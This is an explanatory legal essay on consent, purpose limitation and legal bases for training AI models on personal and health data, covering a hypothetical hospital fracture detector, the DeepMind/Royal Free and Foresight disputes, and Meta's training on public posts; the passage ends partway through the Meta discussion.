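# Personal and health data in AI training: consent, purpose limitation and synthetic substitutes under data protection law

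## What the law asks before a person's record may train a model

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. The main such law in Europe is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied to companies, hospitals and public bodies since May 2018. It covers an organisation in Europe that trains an AI system on records about people, whether these are social media posts, customer files or hospital notes. The rules are strictest for health records, which the GDPR forbids organisations to use unless an exception applies. Some developers seek permission, through the patient's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary. Others try to keep their work outside the GDPR by removing names from records, arguing that a finished model contains nobody's data, or training on artificial records that imitate real ones.

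Suppose a hospital has 100,000 X-rays taken to treat patients and now wants to use them to train a program that marks likely fractures on new images. Its engineers will copy the images from the archive, label those that show a fracture, train the program on most of them, and hold back the rest to measure how often it errs. Each step is "processing", which Article 4 of the GDPR defines as any operation on personal data, from collection and storage to use and erasure. Testing therefore needs permission just as training does. A hospital that only wants to test a manufacturer's fracture detector on its own archive before buying it is also processing its patients' data.

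### Whether the X-rays are personal data, and who answers for them

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data are information relating to a person who has been identified or could be. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the body in which Europe's national regulators agree on how to interpret the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, split the definition into two questions: does the information relate to a person, and can anyone identify that person? Medical records and pictures of someone, including X-rays, relate to that person by their content. Whether the person is identifiable depends on how likely identification is. Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles, covers all the means that the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their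 cost, the time they take and the available technology. There is little doubt that patients can be identified in the hospital's archive, where each image is stored with a name and a patient number.

The hospital might replace the names with codes and keep the list that links the two. The images are then pseudonymised data, because a person with the list can still tell whose they are, and for the hospital the GDPR applies in full. Data are anonymous when nobody can identify a person from them by any means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and the GDPR does not apply to them. Synthetic data are artificial records sampled from a model fitted to real ones. Fitting that model counts as processing the real records, so the hospital still needs permission at the start if it uses synthetic data.

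Whether coded images are anonymous can depend on who holds them. In an EDPB example, a hospital sends coded extracts of patient records to an independent research institute, which must judge from its own position whether it could identify anyone. The fines on the health data company IQVIA concern when coded data count as anonymous. A contractor that trains a model on the hospital's instructions must judge from the hospital's position, so it cannot call the images anonymous merely because it lacks the key to the code.

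X-rays are also data concerning health, which under recital 35 of the GDPR includes anything that comes from "the testing or examination of a body part". This covers an X-ray of a wrist even if the wrist is healthy. Some of the patients will have died since their X-rays were taken, and the GDPR does not protect dead people's data, though individual countries may.

The controller decides the purposes and means of the processing and is responsible for it. In the simplest case this is the hospital. The radiologist who runs the project generally acts under the hospital's authority and is not a controller. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which the Board adopted in draft on 15 April 2026, cover the main arrangements in which a company supplies the engineers. A company that trains the detector under contract and on the hospital's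 instructions is a processor. If the hospital and the company draft the research protocol together, they are normally joint controllers, even if the company never sees an image, and patients can exercise their rights against either. A contractor that decides on its own to reuse the images for another product breaches the GDPR and becomes a controller for that reuse.

### A legal basis and an exception

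Article 6 of the GDPR requires all processing of personal data to have at least one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. Only consent, the public interest and legitimate interest could apply to training on the X-rays. A contract for treatment does not cover it, because a hospital can set a patient's wrist without training software on the X-ray. No ordinary statute obliges a hospital to build a fracture detector, and no patient's survival depends on one.

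A hospital's choice of legal basis depends partly on whether it is public or private. Public authorities may not rely on legitimate interest when they perform their tasks, so a public hospital will usually rely on the public interest, which must be grounded in Union or national law. The EDPB accepts a law that authorises research in a certain field without specifying how to carry it out. A private hospital can use such a law if it covers private bodies. Otherwise it can try legitimate interest, which requires weighing the interests involved, the main issue in Meta's training on public posts. The EDPB would often give scientific research significant weight in that balance, whether or not the researcher hopes to make money.

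Even with a legal basis, Article 9 prohibits the hospital from processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exception for medical diagnosis and the provision of care covered taking the X-ray, but it is a poor fit for using the image to build a tool for other patients. The exceptions more likely to apply are explicit consent (point a); public interest in public health, including the quality and safety of health care and medical devices (point i); and scientific research (point j).

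Points (i) and (j) lift the ban only on the basis of a Union or national law that contains specific safeguards for the people concerned. Without such a law, even a project that sounds like research, such as building a fracture detector, cannot rely on either point. The EDPB lists some national provisions intended for this purpose, including section 27(1) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, section 10 of Denmark's Data Protection Act and section 110 of Italy's Data Protection Code, but cautions that it has not analysed any of them. Article 9(4) also lets each country add its own conditions for health, genetic and biometric data. The same project, using the same images, can therefore go ahead under a statute in one country and need every patient's explicit consent in another. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 Union regulation, supplies a common statute for much of this secondary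 use, meaning the use of health records for something other than the care of the patient they describe.

### Consent, old records and withdrawal

Consent under the EU's GDPR is a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of agreement, made by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Under recital 32, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count. If the hospital tells patients in writing that it will use their X-rays unless they object, this opt-out is not consent, and the hospital needs another legal basis. For consent to be informed, the patient must know at least who the controller is and what the data will be used for. The hospital must be able to prove that the patient agreed, and for health data the agreement must be explicit.

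A patient who signs a treatment form has not given valid consent under data protection law for their record to train a model. Consent to take part in a study, which medical ethics requires to protect a person's dignity and bodily integrity, may not be enough either. The EDPB allows a hospital to ask for participation and data processing on the same form, provided that patients can tell the two requests apart.

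It is harder to tell whether a patient can consent freely. Under Recital 43, consent is doubtful wherever there is a clear imbalance between the parties, especially if the controller is a public authority, and a patient in a public hospital is not obviously in a strong position. The Board is less strict. It says that being a patient does not by itself make consent unfree, but that a hospital should not rely on the consent of people whose illness severely affects their capacity to give it, and may not make treatment conditional on agreement to unrelated research.

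All of this is feasible for new patients but mostly not for an archive, because people have moved, changed their names, lost the capacity to consent or died. Those who don't answer a letter asking for consent have not consented, and if they tend to be older or sicker than those who reply, the detector will be trained on an unrepresentative sample.

Even a hospital that does not need consent must tell patients about a new purpose before it begins, under Article 13, which is difficult when their addresses are out of date. An institute that receives the images from the hospital is covered by Article 14 instead, which does not require individual notices where these would take a disproportionate effort. The EDPB mentions large patient registries with outdated contact details, and data more than ten years old. Article 13, which applies to whoever collected the data from the patient, has no such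 exception. The EDPB's draft still lets those controllers use websites, notices in clinics and newspaper advertisements when they cannot reasonably obtain contact details. Its footnotes at that point cite a recital of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposal to amend the GDPR. This suggests that the current text does not quite allow these alternatives.

Broad consent is a partial remedy, at least for future records. Recital 33 recognises that researchers often cannot name their exact purpose when they collect data, and would let people consent to "certain areas of scientific research". The Board considers medical research in oncology specific enough, but not "scientific research" alone. The hospital should make up for the vagueness by publishing details of each project as it arises, and should consider measures such as an independent oversight body or a time limit.

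The draft describes a network of university hospitals where patients agree to the use of their coded treatment records across a stated range of medical disciplines. An ethics committee reviews every project before it starts, and projects are announced on a website and in a newsletter. After five years, the hospitals need the patient's renewed consent to add new records, but they may keep using the earlier ones for a specified period. If a project falls outside the agreed area, or outside what patients would reasonably expect, the hospitals must ask for separate consent, which researchers call dynamic consent.

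A patient may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. If a patient withdraws a month after the detector is finished, the training run remains lawful, but the hospital must stop using the image and cannot include it in the training or test set of the next version. The hospital must also delete or anonymise the image unless another legal basis justifies keeping it. Article 17 makes an exception for research that erasure would probably "render impossible or seriously impair", but the EDPB reads the exception narrowly. Losing one image in 100,000 is very unlikely to qualify, though losing one in forty in a study of a rare fracture might.

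Neither article mentions trained models. Whether the hospital has to alter or delete the detector depends on whether the detector still contains that patient's data, which is disputed. If the hospital uses images on the basis of public or legitimate interest instead of consent, patients have no consent to withdraw. They may object on grounds relating to their own situation, but the hospital can refuse if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

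### Training as a second purpose

The hospital collected the X-rays to treat people, and training a model is a different purpose. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, in Article 5(1)(b), a controller that collects data for one specified purpose may not then process them in a way incompatible with it. Unless the new use rests on consent or a suitable law, the controller must assess whether it is compatible. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider: any link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards.

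The link between the two purposes is fairly close for the fracture detector, since doctors took many of the images to look for fractures. The context weighs against reuse, because patients deal with a hospital in confidence and their reasonable expectations matter under recital 50. So does the fact that these are health data. The consequences for any one patient are slight if the images stay inside the hospital, and replacing names with codes reduces them further. The GDPR assigns no weights to these factors and leaves the list open, so two careful lawyers could disagree about the result. They would probably agree that selling the images to an insurer for a pricing model is incompatible with the original purpose.

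Further processing for scientific research does not need this compatibility test, because under Article 5(1)(b) it does not count as incompatible with the original purpose, subject to the safeguards of Article 89. A hospital may therefore skip the test when it reuses the images for research. If it passes them to a university or a company for the recipient's own research, the EDPB would not require the hospital or the recipient to carry out the test.

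It is less clear whether the presumption also settles the legal basis for training. Under Recital 50 of the European Union's regulation, a compatible use needs no separate legal basis, and research is among the "compatible lawful processing operations". Read by itself, the recital would let the hospital reuse its legal basis for treatment when training a model. But the Board treats compatibility and lawfulness as separate questions, so the presumption spares the hospital little more than the compatibility test. The Board still expects the hospital to check that the old basis suits the new use. Public interest and legitimate interest often do, but consent often does not because the patient agreed to something narrower. The exception for health data needs a separate check.

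Article 89 requires researchers to use anonymous data if they can achieve their purpose with it. If they can't, they should use pseudonymised data, and the EDPB would allow directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. Developers of a fracture detector, for example, don't need patients' names, but they may well need codes to keep all of one patient's images in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the detector may score well on the test by recognising a wrist from its training images. The EDPB's other safeguards include ethical review, secure computing environments, penalties for attempts at re-identification, and synthetic data. It adds that a controller should not give people the impression that their data will be anonymous when it will only be pseudonymised.

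### What counts as research, and where commercial development falls

The articles of the GDPR do not define scientific research, but Recital 159 calls for a broad reading that includes "technological development and demonstration" and privately funded work. The Board's draft, open for comment until 25 June (EDPB, 2026), lists six factors: a methodical approach, adherence to ethical standards, verifiable and transparent results, independent researchers, an aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute to science or apply existing knowledge in new ways. A project that meets all six is presumed to be research. One that meets fewer may still qualify, but the controller has to show why.

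Under the draft, a project can count as scientific research even if the company exploits the findings commercially. The example given is a start-up, GSPM AI, that wants to study bias in generative models. It applies to a foundation that requires established methods and public results, works with a university faculty, submits to the university's ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing is not doing scientific research, because its own marketing staff do the work, nobody outside reviews it, and the results stay in the company. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet on the draft, suggests that organisations ask themselves whether their project is "purely an internal data analytics exercise".

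Much commercial AI development falls between GSPM AI and the retailer, but the draft gives no example of it. One example would be a company whose qualified engineers train a fracture detector for sale, test it carefully and publish little. Keeping the code secret would not necessarily disqualify the company, because the Board accepts limits on transparency to protect trade secrets and intellectual property. Independence is a greater difficulty, because the Board wants the research team to be free to define its questions and publish its results, and few product teams could claim that.

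The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2026), a think tank, objected that the factors may in practice narrow a concept of research that the EU legislature deliberately made broad. Its concerns include peer review, publication and the independence of researchers. It pointed to the OECD's Frascati Manual, a standard reference for research statistics, which defines research to include applied research and experimental development. The objection has some force, since recital 159 mentions technological development and does not require researchers to publish their results. However, the Board presents its factors as indications, so a company that lacks one or two of them can still argue its case, though it may not try if it is unsure of persuading a regulator.

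The hospital has a good claim to be doing research if it writes a protocol, obtains an ethical review and publishes how many fractures the detector misses. If a manufacturer later wants the same images only to tune a product already on sale, that claim no longer helps, and the compatibility test applies again.

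## English patient records: DeepMind at the Royal Free and the Foresight model

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave the AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app, saying this was part of their care. In December 2023 university researchers obtained approval to train a model called Foresight on the records of almost everyone in England, using data that the National Health Service (NHS) had gathered for work on Covid-19. As in the example of the hospital and its X-rays, someone already held the records for a lawful purpose, and the dispute was over whether that purpose covered the new use.

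Two bodies of law apply to patient records in England. The first is the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the United Kingdom kept when it left the European Union, which has much the same rules on legal bases, health data and purpose limitation. The second is the common-law duty of confidentiality that doctors and hospitals owe to patients. They may disclose what they learn from a patient only with consent, under a statute, or for an overriding public interest. Consent under this duty can be implied, unlike consent under the GDPR, and the Royal Free relied on implied consent.

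### Safety testing as "direct care"

The app, Streams, alerted hospital staff to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that shows up in blood tests. It used a standard NHS formula, not machine learning, to compare a patient's latest level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, with earlier results. But the arguments also apply to medical AI, since testing a trained model needs permission too.

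The hospital signed its agreement with Google UK, an affiliate of DeepMind, on 30 September 2015. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the agreement covered partial, identifiable records of people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, along with data from the hospital's existing electronic system. DeepMind began using this data for clinical safety testing on 18 November.

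Nobody asked the patients for consent. The hospital argued that the common law implies consent when a hospital shares records for "direct care", meaning the care of the patient they describe (IBTimes UK, *London hospital acted 'inappropriately' for sharing 1.6m records with Google's AI firm*). The law firm Osborne Clarke gives an ordinary example in *Developing health apps*: no one asks a patient whether the triage nurse may show her notes to the emergency doctor, because she came to hospital to be seen by the right people. An app that sends her blood results to a kidney specialist's phone does a similar job. Introducing such an app untested would endanger patients, so there is some case for counting the testing as part of the care.

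The transfer mostly served the care of people other than the patients whose records were copied. medConfidential (2017), a group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, had complained about the copying of records of people who had never had a blood test at the hospital or would never return to it. Streams could not help these people. Even kidney patients whose records were used in the test gained nothing from it, because any benefit went to people who fell ill once the app was ready. Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, also found that the hospital had transferred the records to test the app and not to treat the patients. In her letter, which Verdict quotes, she did not dispute that the app would be valuable.

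The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, the law then in force. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), counted failures under at least four of the Act's eight principles. The ICO held that safety testing was not direct care, that the hospital had not adequately told patients about it, and that the hospital had not shown that using so many records was proportionate. Because the testing was not direct care, the hospital could not rely on implied consent, and A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* identifies no other obvious condition that would have let it use the records without asking patients.

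The same law firm called DeepMind's involvement largely a red herring. Most of the ICO's criticisms would have applied equally if the Royal Free had built and tested Streams itself, because testing software would still not have been treatment.

The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to comply in future, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an outside audit, but did not fine it. The Royal Free kept using Streams despite the breach, and within two years it had become part of routine care there.

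### Prismall v Google

Andrew Prismall then sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He used a representative action, in which one claimant sues for everyone with the "same interest" without their having to join. The Supreme Court had already made this route very narrow in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a claim about the tracking of iPhone users. Panopticon's *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (2024) explains that the Supreme Court read data protection law as giving no damages for mere loss of control over data, and that a judge had to assess each person's damage individually. Prismall therefore relied on misuse of private information, a different wrong for which courts can award damages for loss of control.

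The High Court struck out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. To treat 1.6 million people as having the same interest, a court must ignore their individual circumstances, such as their illness, the amount of detail in their records and their distress. The claim then rests on a hypothetical person who has only what everyone in the class shares. UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) calls this person the "lowest common denominator". If that person would lose, the whole action fails.

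In a class this large, some people will have visited the hospital once for something trivial, and some will have talked publicly about their treatment. According to Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action*, the Court of Appeal concluded that not every member had a realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or an intrusion serious enough to meet the minimum threshold for a claim.

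The more patients a hospital's disclosure affects, the more likely the class is to include someone with almost no grounds for complaint. A patient whose record showed an abortion or an HIV diagnosis would have a much stronger claim if they sued alone, but few people would risk the legal costs for a modest award. Neither court had to decide whether the transfer wronged such a patient. They also did not rule on whether safety testing was direct care, so the ICO's 2017 decision remains the main authority on that question.

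### How Foresight predicts the next medical event

Foresight predicts illness roughly as a chatbot predicts text. Its developers, at University College London and King's College London, arranged each person's records as a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, operations and prescriptions. Given the beginning of a sequence, the model assigns a probability to each possible next event. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the event that actually followed.

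To look further ahead, a researcher can draw one event according to these probabilities, add it to the patient's history and repeat the step many times. If a heart attack occurs in 80 of 1,000 futures simulated this way, the estimated risk is 8%, with no need for a separate heart attack model. The developers' poster, *Foresight-SDE*, describes a vocabulary of about 40,000 codes and lists applications including demand forecasting, risk prediction and the imitation of clinical trials.

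The first version, described in *Foresight* (2022), was much smaller. It drew on doctors' written notes from two London NHS trusts, King's College Hospital and South London and Maudsley, and on a public American dataset of intensive care patients. Language software first extracted the medical concepts from the notes. The national version covers far more people but has less information about each of them. In NIHR UCLH BRC's announcement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, one of the model's researchers called the data "broad but shallow" because they lacked clinicians' notes, blood results and scans.

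The reported size of the training data varies by version. The poster lists 51 million patients and 13 billion events, while the developers' later slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), list 57 million people, eight datasets and about 8 billion events. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* also gives 57 million people, with events from 2018 to 2023.

The developers trained the model inside the Secure Data Environment of NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England. Approved researchers work there on records from which NHS England has removed names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, and staff check any results before they leave the environment. The model also stays there. Companies supplied computing power, but according to the developers' slides they have no access to the data or the model and no influence on the research questions.

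### The Covid-19 records and what doctors were promised

Most of the dispute concerns one dataset, the coded records of general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors nearly everyone in England registers with. Each practice is the controller of its own patients' records. In 2020 the health secretary directed the NHS to collect these records centrally for the pandemic, which obliged practices to hand them over. The collection still runs every month and includes diagnoses, medicines, test results and vaccinations.

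NHS England set out the terms in a public notice, most recently updated in February 2026. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) supported the collection on 15 April 2020 as a temporary response to an emergency. NHS England promised to consult both bodies on all requests for the data, and to submit requests for individual-level records to two advisory panels. The permitted uses are all "COVID-19 purposes", a long list that covers trends in the disease and the risks to public health, patients' access to services as a "direct or indirect result" of Covid-19, and research and planning related to it.

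The Foresight team obtained the records through a consortium that studies Covid-19 and heart disease. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charitable company that promotes research on health data, leads the consortium through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. The project's entry in the research register, HDR UK's *CCU078*, is titled "a generative AI model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic" and gives an approval date of 22 December 2023. It lists 29 datasets, including the GP collection, hospital admissions, deaths, maternity records, mental health services and several national heart audits.

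The GPs' representatives found out after the developers publicised the model in May 2025. Their joint committee on information technology wrote to NHS England, saying it was "very surprised and extremely concerned", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the ICO. In a statement published by RCGP (2025), its chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". NHS England paused the project in early June while its data protection officer carried out a review.

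Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) quotes NHS England as saying in its defence that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement with the consortium. The GPs' representatives replied that nobody had told them about Foresight. medConfidential's complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), cites official minutes that place the group's discussions of the agreement on 24 June 2020 and 28 July 2021. The Foresight project began more than two years after the second meeting, so both statements can be true.

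In between, an approvals board at HDR UK's data science centre had decided which new projects could start under the existing agreement. Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025) reproduces an answer in which Baroness Merron, a health minister, gave part of the explanation. She said the agreement was older than NHS England's Advisory Group for Data, the panel that now scrutinises such requests. That explains why the panel gave no advice at the outset, but it is a weaker excuse for the lack of advice in December 2023, when the panel existed and a quite different kind of project arose.

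NHS England ended this arrangement in June 2025 and sent the consortium's pending projects to the advisory panel. The panel declined to support most of them, according to medConfidential's reading of the minutes. This suggests that HDR UK's board had been applying a looser standard, though it does not show that Foresight would have failed the same review.

### Whether a general model was Covid-19 research

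The developers had a reasonable medical case for using patients' full medical histories. Covid-19 was most dangerous to people with other conditions, so a model needs those histories to predict who will become seriously ill. The pandemic also delayed operations and diagnoses, and measuring these indirect effects requires data on heart disease and cancer as well as infections. In the register, the applicants explained that earlier Covid-19 models were each built for one narrow question, such as the risk of death on admission to hospital, and that a general model could be applied to new questions in the next pandemic.

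They could also argue that compliance with data protection law depends on the purpose for which a controller processes data, not on what else the resulting model can do. A statistician who fits a model of Covid-19 deaths may end up with a good model of pneumonia deaths, and breaks no rule merely by having it. The developers' slides state that the data were available only for Covid-19 research, and the announcement from University College London's hospitals also describes the model's scope as restricted to such research.

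But the applicants described a wider purpose in their statement of public benefit in the register. They anticipated "a single model for all diseases in all individuals", with uses such as virtual screening, early warning of emergency admissions and simulated drug trials. They also mentioned the government's ambition to own "sovereign foundation models". None of this depends on Covid-19. When the developers announced the model, they emphasised heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses.

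It is also hard to define the purpose of processing only by the questions researchers later put to a model. Training is itself processing, and here it used every kind of event in the records, including those unrelated to the pandemic. If a plan to ask about Covid-19 afterwards were enough, the restriction would exclude hardly any general model, because a model of all diseases can always be used to study one of them.

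The government's later conduct also counts against a broad reading. In February 2026 the health secretary issued a new direction allowing NHS England to share the same GP records for other health research. Gray (2026), NHS England's director of privacy, told its board in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* that the data "can currently only be shared for COVID-19 research". The new route requires each participant's explicit consent, or a lawful procedure for people who lack the capacity to give it. Three large volunteer studies, UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England, were seeking approval to use it. The direction would have been unnecessary if research on any disease had already counted as a Covid-19 purpose.

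The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which data were originally collected, and Foresight, as an academic project, probably qualified as scientific research. This presumption does not justify the wider plan, however, because it does not expand NHS England's power to collect and share the GP records. A minister granted that power for one purpose, through the Covid-19 direction.

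On balance, the objectors have the better argument about the project as its applicants described it. It would have been much easier to defend a narrower project that trained a model on the histories to predict pandemic outcomes specified in advance.

### What has happened since the pause

The ICO seems to have been more lenient, but the available account of its conclusions comes from a party to the dispute, the campaign group medConfidential. The ICO itself has released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO treated NHS England, not HDR UK, as the controller. It also reports that the ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid-19 project, but found that the team had not followed NHS England's rules.

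The project was still on hold in August 2026, when its researchers released a preprint. In passages that medConfidential quotes, they said they had trained several versions of the model, one on the full dataset, and had begun testing predictions of the direct and indirect outcomes of Covid-19. They had not asked to export any results before the pause, so NHS England's staff had not cleared any figures on the national model's accuracy for release.

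medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) asks what the developers' claims of success in May 2025 could have rested on. For the national model, there is no good public answer. The researchers did have published results from the earlier version in the two London trusts, which showed that the method could forecast disorders and treatments there. Those results gave them grounds for optimism about a national version, but not for presenting its benefits as established.

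Control over the records may soon change as well. The Health Bill would transfer NHS England's data functions to the health secretary, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a trainee GP, objects to a proposed shift in control over patient records from clinicians to politicians. In the Foresight case, the GPs' representatives obtained the pause, and their influence came partly from the practices' position as controllers of the original records.

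### How the opt-outs applied

Patients in England have two ways to refuse uses of their records beyond their own care. A "Type 1" objection, registered with a GP practice, stops the practice from sharing identifiable records for anything except the patient's own care. Through the national data opt-out, introduced in 2018, patients can tell the whole health service not to use their confidential information for research and planning. In the early 2020s about 5% of patients, a little over three million people, had registered a national opt-out.

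NHS England did not have to respect Type 1 objections or the national opt-out when it collected the GP records, because the law required practices to supply them. It agreed with the National Data Guardian, the BMA and the RCGP to honour Type 1 objections anyway, but it did not apply the national opt-out to the collection. When researchers ask for the data, NHS England decides case by case whether to apply the national opt-out, and generally does not for Covid-19 work. So whether Foresight was really a Covid-19 project also mattered to people who had used the national opt-out.

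NHS England also said it did not apply the national opt-out because the records were de-identified. The training data could therefore include people who had used only that opt-out. A Type 1 objection kept a person's GP record out but, as ZME Science reported, did not cover the other datasets, such as hospital admissions. The NHS therefore offered patients no way to keep all their records out of the training data.

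A spokesperson for NHS England told reporters that the GDPR did not apply because the data were anonymised. DESIblitz quotes the remark and legal experts' objection that de-identified data are not the same as anonymous data. The objection is sound, because NHS England had replaced the direct identifiers with codes but left each person's medical events linked and dated. medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three children. The combination of their birth dates is almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who knows those dates could find the rest of her history.

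Secure premises and contracts make such a search unlikely, which is a good reason to allow research there. But NHS England also holds the identified originals, so the coded records remain personal data at least for NHS England. Whether the trained model also contains personal data is a separate question.

### What the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed

Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, the same month as the pause. Understanding Patient Data's *State Of The Nation Report* (2026) places the Act among the measures central to NHS reform. It amends the UK GDPR and moves several rules on research from the recitals into binding text.

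Scientific research now means "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded and whether commercial or not, and it expressly includes technological development. A company that trains a fracture detector for sale would find this definition easier to satisfy than the six factors in the EDPB's draft, since it does not mention independence or publication. The company's work must still reasonably be described as scientific, which may be difficult if engineers are only tuning a finished product.

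The Act lets people consent to an area of scientific research when the researchers cannot yet identify the exact purposes. The researchers must follow recognised ethical standards and, where the research allows, let participants consent to only part of it. This resembles recital 33 of the EU's GDPR but has the force of law. The Act does not relax the other requirements of valid consent.

The Act also restates when a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Research with the required safeguards qualifies automatically, much as before. But if the controller collected the data on the basis of consent, reusing it for research generally requires fresh consent. Controllers that collected data directly from people no longer have to notify each of them about a new research purpose if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. This makes it easier for a British hospital to reuse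 an archive of old X-rays for research than for a French one, which is still bound by the EU's Article 13.

These changes would have made little difference to either dispute. The Royal Free might now argue that safety testing was scientific research, but the Act does not change the common law duty of confidentiality, and implied consent to treatment still would not cover the transfer. Foresight's developers needed permission to use the GP records for something other than Covid-19, not a broader definition of research. The Act does not give that permission, and the direction of February 2026 gives it only for patients who have explicitly agreed or who lack the capacity to decide.

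## Meta's training on public posts: legitimate interest in place of consent

Since 27 May 2025 Meta has trained its AI models on posts that adults in the European Union have made public on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on legitimate interest instead of asking them for consent. Unlike NHS England when it collected the GP records, Meta had no statute to rely on. The dispute was largely over whether Meta's interest outweighed those of the people in the posts. The posts go back to the day each user joined, and some describe illnesses, so the dispute also involved the GDPR's ban on processing health data.

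### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) regulates Meta, whose European subsidiary is in Dublin. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train a large language model on its adult users' data, according to a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association that later took Meta to court. On 10 June Meta announced that training would begin on 26 June. The privacy group noyb, founded by the activist Max Schrems, complained to regulators in eleven countries. *AI training with user data*, from heise online, reports that noyb criticised, among other things, the requirement that users give personal reasons for objecting. The DPC also had concerns, and Meta postponed the training.

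In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, because national regulators had no common position on AI models. The Board adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that December. It accepted that a developer can train a model on the basis of legitimate interest, but left regulators to judge each case. Meta returned to the DPC with a revised plan, and the DPC consulted the other regulators and recommended further changes. Meta's safeguards included a right to object and measures to de-identify the training data. The DPC did not forbid the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

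Meta announced the new start date on 14 April 2025 and notified users in its apps and by email. Users had about six weeks to object. The training data would include comments, profile pictures, activity in public groups, reviews on Facebook's marketplace, and photos and videos from public Instagram accounts. Meta would also use people's exchanges with its AI assistant.

The consumer association applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May for an injunction. Meanwhile, Hamburg's data protection commissioner started an urgent procedure to keep Meta from training on the data of people in Germany for at least three more months, the law firm Taylor Wessing reported in *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). The court refused the injunction on 23 May, a day after the hearing. To keep the European position consistent, the commissioner then dropped his plan, and Meta began training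 on the announced date.

The Cologne judges decided in summary proceedings, in which Meta only had to show that the facts it relied on were more likely true than not. Their decision ended those proceedings, but a full trial remained possible (heise online's *Urgent decision*).

### A lawful interest

A controller that relies on legitimate interest must meet three conditions: it must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. For the first condition, the EDPB asks whether the interest is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. Its examples of legitimate interests include developing a conversational agent to assist users.

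Meta's plan was close to that example. It wanted to offer an assistant that was familiar with regional customs and could answer questions during chats, help plan holidays and draft texts. The Cologne court accepted this as a legitimate interest because commercial aims can qualify and Meta was about to start. Few developers with a definite product in mind will fail to show a legitimate interest. For general-purpose models with no settled use, the Board has since recommended stating the broader objective, such as whether the model is for research or for sale.

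### Whether Meta needed everyone's posts

The necessity test compares the planned processing with less intrusive ways of reaching the same goal. If a developer could reach that goal equally well with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary. The Board also wants regulators to consider how much data is involved.

The consumer association proposed that Meta train on anonymous or synthetic data, or only on people's exchanges with its assistant. It also argued that Meta had to show why it needed each item. The court found no sufficiently reliable alternative, at least on the evidence available in urgent proceedings. It thought that impossible conditions would defeat the Board's acceptance of legitimate interest as a basis for training. It considered scraping the open web more intrusive, because Meta's safeguards would not apply there, and less useful for learning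 regional customs.

Schrems's simpler alternative was to train only on the posts of people who agree. The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data* reports his estimate that consent from 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users, or about 40 million people, would be enough for its AI to learn the EU's languages. Meta argued in a later case that obtaining consent would be disproportionate.

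Meta could easily have asked for consent in the message it was already sending to tell users they could object. The difficulty was that many people would probably ignore the request. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, had recently pointed out that a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors could have asked the members first.

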